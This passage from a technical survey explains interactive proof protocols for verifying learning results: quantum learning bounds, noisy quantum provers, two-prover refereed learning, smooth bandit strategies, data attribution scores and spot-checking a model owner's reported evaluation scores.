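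*Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) extends this argument to many other tasks in which the verifier must distinguish one fully known situation, such as pure noise, from many alternatives. As in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, the verifier can simulate the honest prover, so any protocol for the task gives a test that uses about as much data but no prover. Similarly, exchanging classical messages with a prover that has plenty of quantum memory doesn't help a quantum verifier that has little, although quantum messages do help with some of these tasks.

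The argument covers any learning problem whose solution would also settle a task of this form. Verified learning and the step that turns its result into an answer must then together use at least as much data as the task requires without a prover. This limit still allows a saving if telling the situations apart takes less data than learning. For shattered points with coin-toss labels, the first takes order √d examples and learning takes order d. The quantum protocol for noisy parities avoids the limit because its promise excludes pure noise.

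### Provers with noisy quantum computers

Today's quantum computers make errors. If each measured bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, all the bits of a set described by 1,000 bits are correct in only about one in 23,000 measurements. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises* (Ma, Su and Deng, 2024) gives a classical algorithm that recovers the large coefficients despite such errors.

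The algorithm builds the sets one bit at a time. At each step it extends each beginning on a short list by 0 and by 1, matches every noisy measurement to the closest candidate, and keeps the candidates with the most matches. To find every coefficient of size at least τ, it keeps at most 2/τ² beginnings, so it compares at most 4/τ² candidates at a step, or 16 for τ = 0.5. Noise moves a measurement to any particular wrong candidate with probability at most the error rate per bit. With an error rate of up to τ²/10, or 2.5% here, at least 60% of the measurements therefore match the right candidate. The algorithm needs on the order of log(n/δ)/τ⁴ measurements.

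In the resulting protocol, the prover sends its raw measurements, and the verifier corrects them and checks the list. The verifier rejects if the squares add up to less than 1 − τ²/2, which is enough to detect a missing coefficient of size τ. The check takes order 1/τ⁶ random examples, and choosing the best parity takes another 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 164 examples, ignoring constants, compared with 160,000 for the stricter test. But soundness now depends on the promise. If it is false, a dishonest prover could hide a coefficient of almost 0.5.

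The protocol assumes that labels are fixed and that the verifier's own examples contain no errors. Ma and colleagues prove these results and propose an experiment on existing hardware, such as trapped ions or superconducting qubits.

### Two provers, at least one of them honest

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. *Refereed Learning* gives the laboratory two provers. At least one of them is honest, but the laboratory doesn't know which.

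In the simplest protocol, the verifier draws on the order of 1/η² inputs and asks both provers for the two models' predictions and the correct answers. If the provers agree on everything, all the answers are true, because one prover is honest. If they disagree, the verifier runs its only experiment to check one disputed value, and believes the prover who was right about it. The verifier then picks the model with fewer errors, whose loss is at most η above that of the better model.

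Comparing two models' losses on a random sample of all inputs is too crude when both models are very accurate. If one errs on two inputs in a million and the other on one, a typical sample of 10,000 inputs contains no errors by either. The verifier can save effort by looking only at inputs on which the models disagree, since all other inputs affect both losses equally. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. A random sample of on the order of 1/ε² disagreements is enough to choose a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one.

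The provers help the verifier find such inputs. Suppose each input has 100 bits and the first prover claims that the models disagree on 1,000 inputs, 400 that begin with 0 and 600 that begin with 1. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong. The second prover points to a wrong count, the first prover splits it by the next bit, and after 100 steps the dispute concerns a single input, which the verifier can check. The provers then swap roles.

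To draw a random input from the 1,000, the verifier picks a random number, say 617, and asks for the 617th input in numerical order. It uses the same procedure to check that exactly 616 of the 1,000 come before it. For n-bit inputs, the whole protocol takes one query to the correct answers and (1 + 1/ε²)·poly(n) bits of communication. With one prover, a comparable guarantee would require the correct answers for almost all inputs. For other kinds of loss, where some errors are worse than others, the protocol guarantees a factor of 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

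The verifier must be able to choose its query and look up each input's probability. If it has only random labelled examples, it needs at least order 1/η of them for an additive error of η, as in query delegation. The same bound applies if it can make queries but knows the input distribution only through samples.

Honest provers may have to examine all 2^n inputs to count the disagreements. *Refereed Learning* shows that this can't be avoided in general, since fast provers could solve 3-SAT. Honest provers can be fast in special cases, such as when each model depends on only about log n known bits.

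The guarantee is weaker than that of PAC verification because the protocol compares only two given models, and both may be far from the best in a class. It also fails if both provers tell the same lie, but two sellers of rival models have a reason to expose each other. A related protocol that uses competing provers to check computations is already in commercial use. Research on AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, rests on a similar idea but has different methods and goals.

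### Strategies in bandits and games

A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. A strategy assigns a probability to each arm, and a player learns about an arm by trying it. *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games* (Christ, Reichman and Shafer, 2025) studies how to use fewer trials than there are arms to verify that a strategy is close to optimal.

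This doesn't work if a strategy may put all its probability on one arm. If only one of a million arms is good, a dishonest prover could hide it, and a verifier that tries a few thousand arms would probably miss it. The protocols therefore concern *smooth* strategies, which don't put too much probability on any arm.

For example, suppose payoffs are fixed numbers between 0 and 1 and no arm may have a probability above 1/10,000. The best smooth strategy then spreads its choices evenly over the 10,000 best arms. A prover who lies about one arm's payoff can change the value of a strategy by at most 1/10,000. To change it by 0.1, the prover must lie about at least 1,000 arms, and trying 3,000 arms at random will expose at least one of these lies with 95% probability. Finding the 10,000 best arms without help could require trying most of the million.

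Sending a table of a million payoffs takes a lot of communication, and the paper also shows how cryptographic tools can reduce it. The paper's verifier provably needs fewer trials than a learner.

The same idea applies to games in which each of k players chooses among n actions and the payoffs are unknown. If the other players' strategies are fixed, each of a player's actions is like an arm whose payoff is an average over the other players' choices. As in PAC verification, the guarantee is near-optimality, but the benchmark has to be the best *smooth* strategy because the verifier could miss a single excellent action.

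### Crediting the training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a model. A company might use these estimates to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* studies a version in which each of N training examples gets a score. To predict how a model trained on a subset of the data would behave, one adds the scores of the included examples and subtracts those of the others. The loss is the average squared error of this prediction over random subsets.

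Testing each prediction requires training another model. Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small networks to compute scores for one collection of images. A contributor who can train only a few hundred can measure the loss of the company's scores, but doesn't know whether other scores would do much better. If the measured loss is 0.22, the best possible loss might be 0.022. A company could exploit this uncertainty by halving every score to halve its payments.

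The verifier can estimate the best possible loss without finding the best scores. It compares models trained on pairs of overlapping subsets. If the subsets have correlation ρ, the average product of the two models' outputs is

B₀ + B₁·ρ + B₂·ρ² + …,

where B₀ comes from the constant part of the output, B₁ from the separate effects of single examples, and each later term from the joint effects of that many examples. A few small values of ρ are enough to estimate B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from the average squared output gives the lowest loss that any set of scores can achieve.

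This estimate takes order 1/ε³ trained models, up to a factor of log(1/δ). The verifier sends the prover the subsets and random seeds, and the prover returns the trained models and its scores. The verifier retrains order 1/ε² of the models as a spot check and trains about as many again to measure the loss of the scores. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the verifier trains on the order of a hundred models and the prover a thousand, in addition to the prover's own work on the scores. The number of models the verifier trains doesn't depend on N. The spot checks require either training that is reproducible from a seed or a reliable way to recognize equivalent models.

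The protocol certifies near-optimality against the class of all possible sets of scores, but a small total loss doesn't protect each contributor. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and each example has an even chance of being in a subset. The excess loss is then the sum of the squared errors in the scores. If a million examples matter equally, the correct scores are at most 0.001 in size. With ε = 0.01, the company could raise a friend's score by 0.1, a hundred times that amount, and still satisfy the guarantee. Limiting every error to 0.001 would require an ε of about one millionth, and the number of models the verifier has to train would then be on the order of a trillion.

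### Checking a model's reported performance

Sometimes the claim is only that a given model has a certain accuracy, or that it gives harmful answers in at most 3% of conversations. A verifier can test such a claim without a benchmark or a prover, but even a few hundred tests may be expensive if human experts have to score each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the model's owner can do most of the scoring.

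Let g be the gap between the error the verifier must accept in a claim and the error it must reject. The verifier collects order 1/g² test cases and sends them to the model's owner, who returns the scores. The verifier then scores only order 1/g of the cases itself. For the $1,000,000 model, the buyer needed 738 examples to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points. With this method, the seller scores all 738 and the buyer rechecks 59 at random. A seller who misreports more than 5% of the scores will fail the check with at least 95% probability. The total error can be up to 10 points, five from chance and five from undetected misreporting.

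The buyer still has to collect all the test cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/g² fresh samples are necessary unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1. If a program generates the test cases from random seeds, the verifier has to generate only on the order of 1/g of them, but the result describes the model's performance on synthetic data.

Two honest experts may also score the same answer differently. To allow for this, the owner reports the total score for the sample and repeatedly splits it into smaller totals. The verifier follows one part at random at each split until it reaches a single case, then rejects with a probability equal to the difference between its own score and the owner's. An honest owner can therefore be rejected only when the two scores differ. The method works if g is more than twice the average disagreement, and the verifier repeats it to make the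 result reliable. For g = 0.05, ignoring constants, the verifier needs about 20 evaluations if the experts always agree and about 56 if they disagree completely on 1% of cases. At 2.5%, the guarantee no longer applies.
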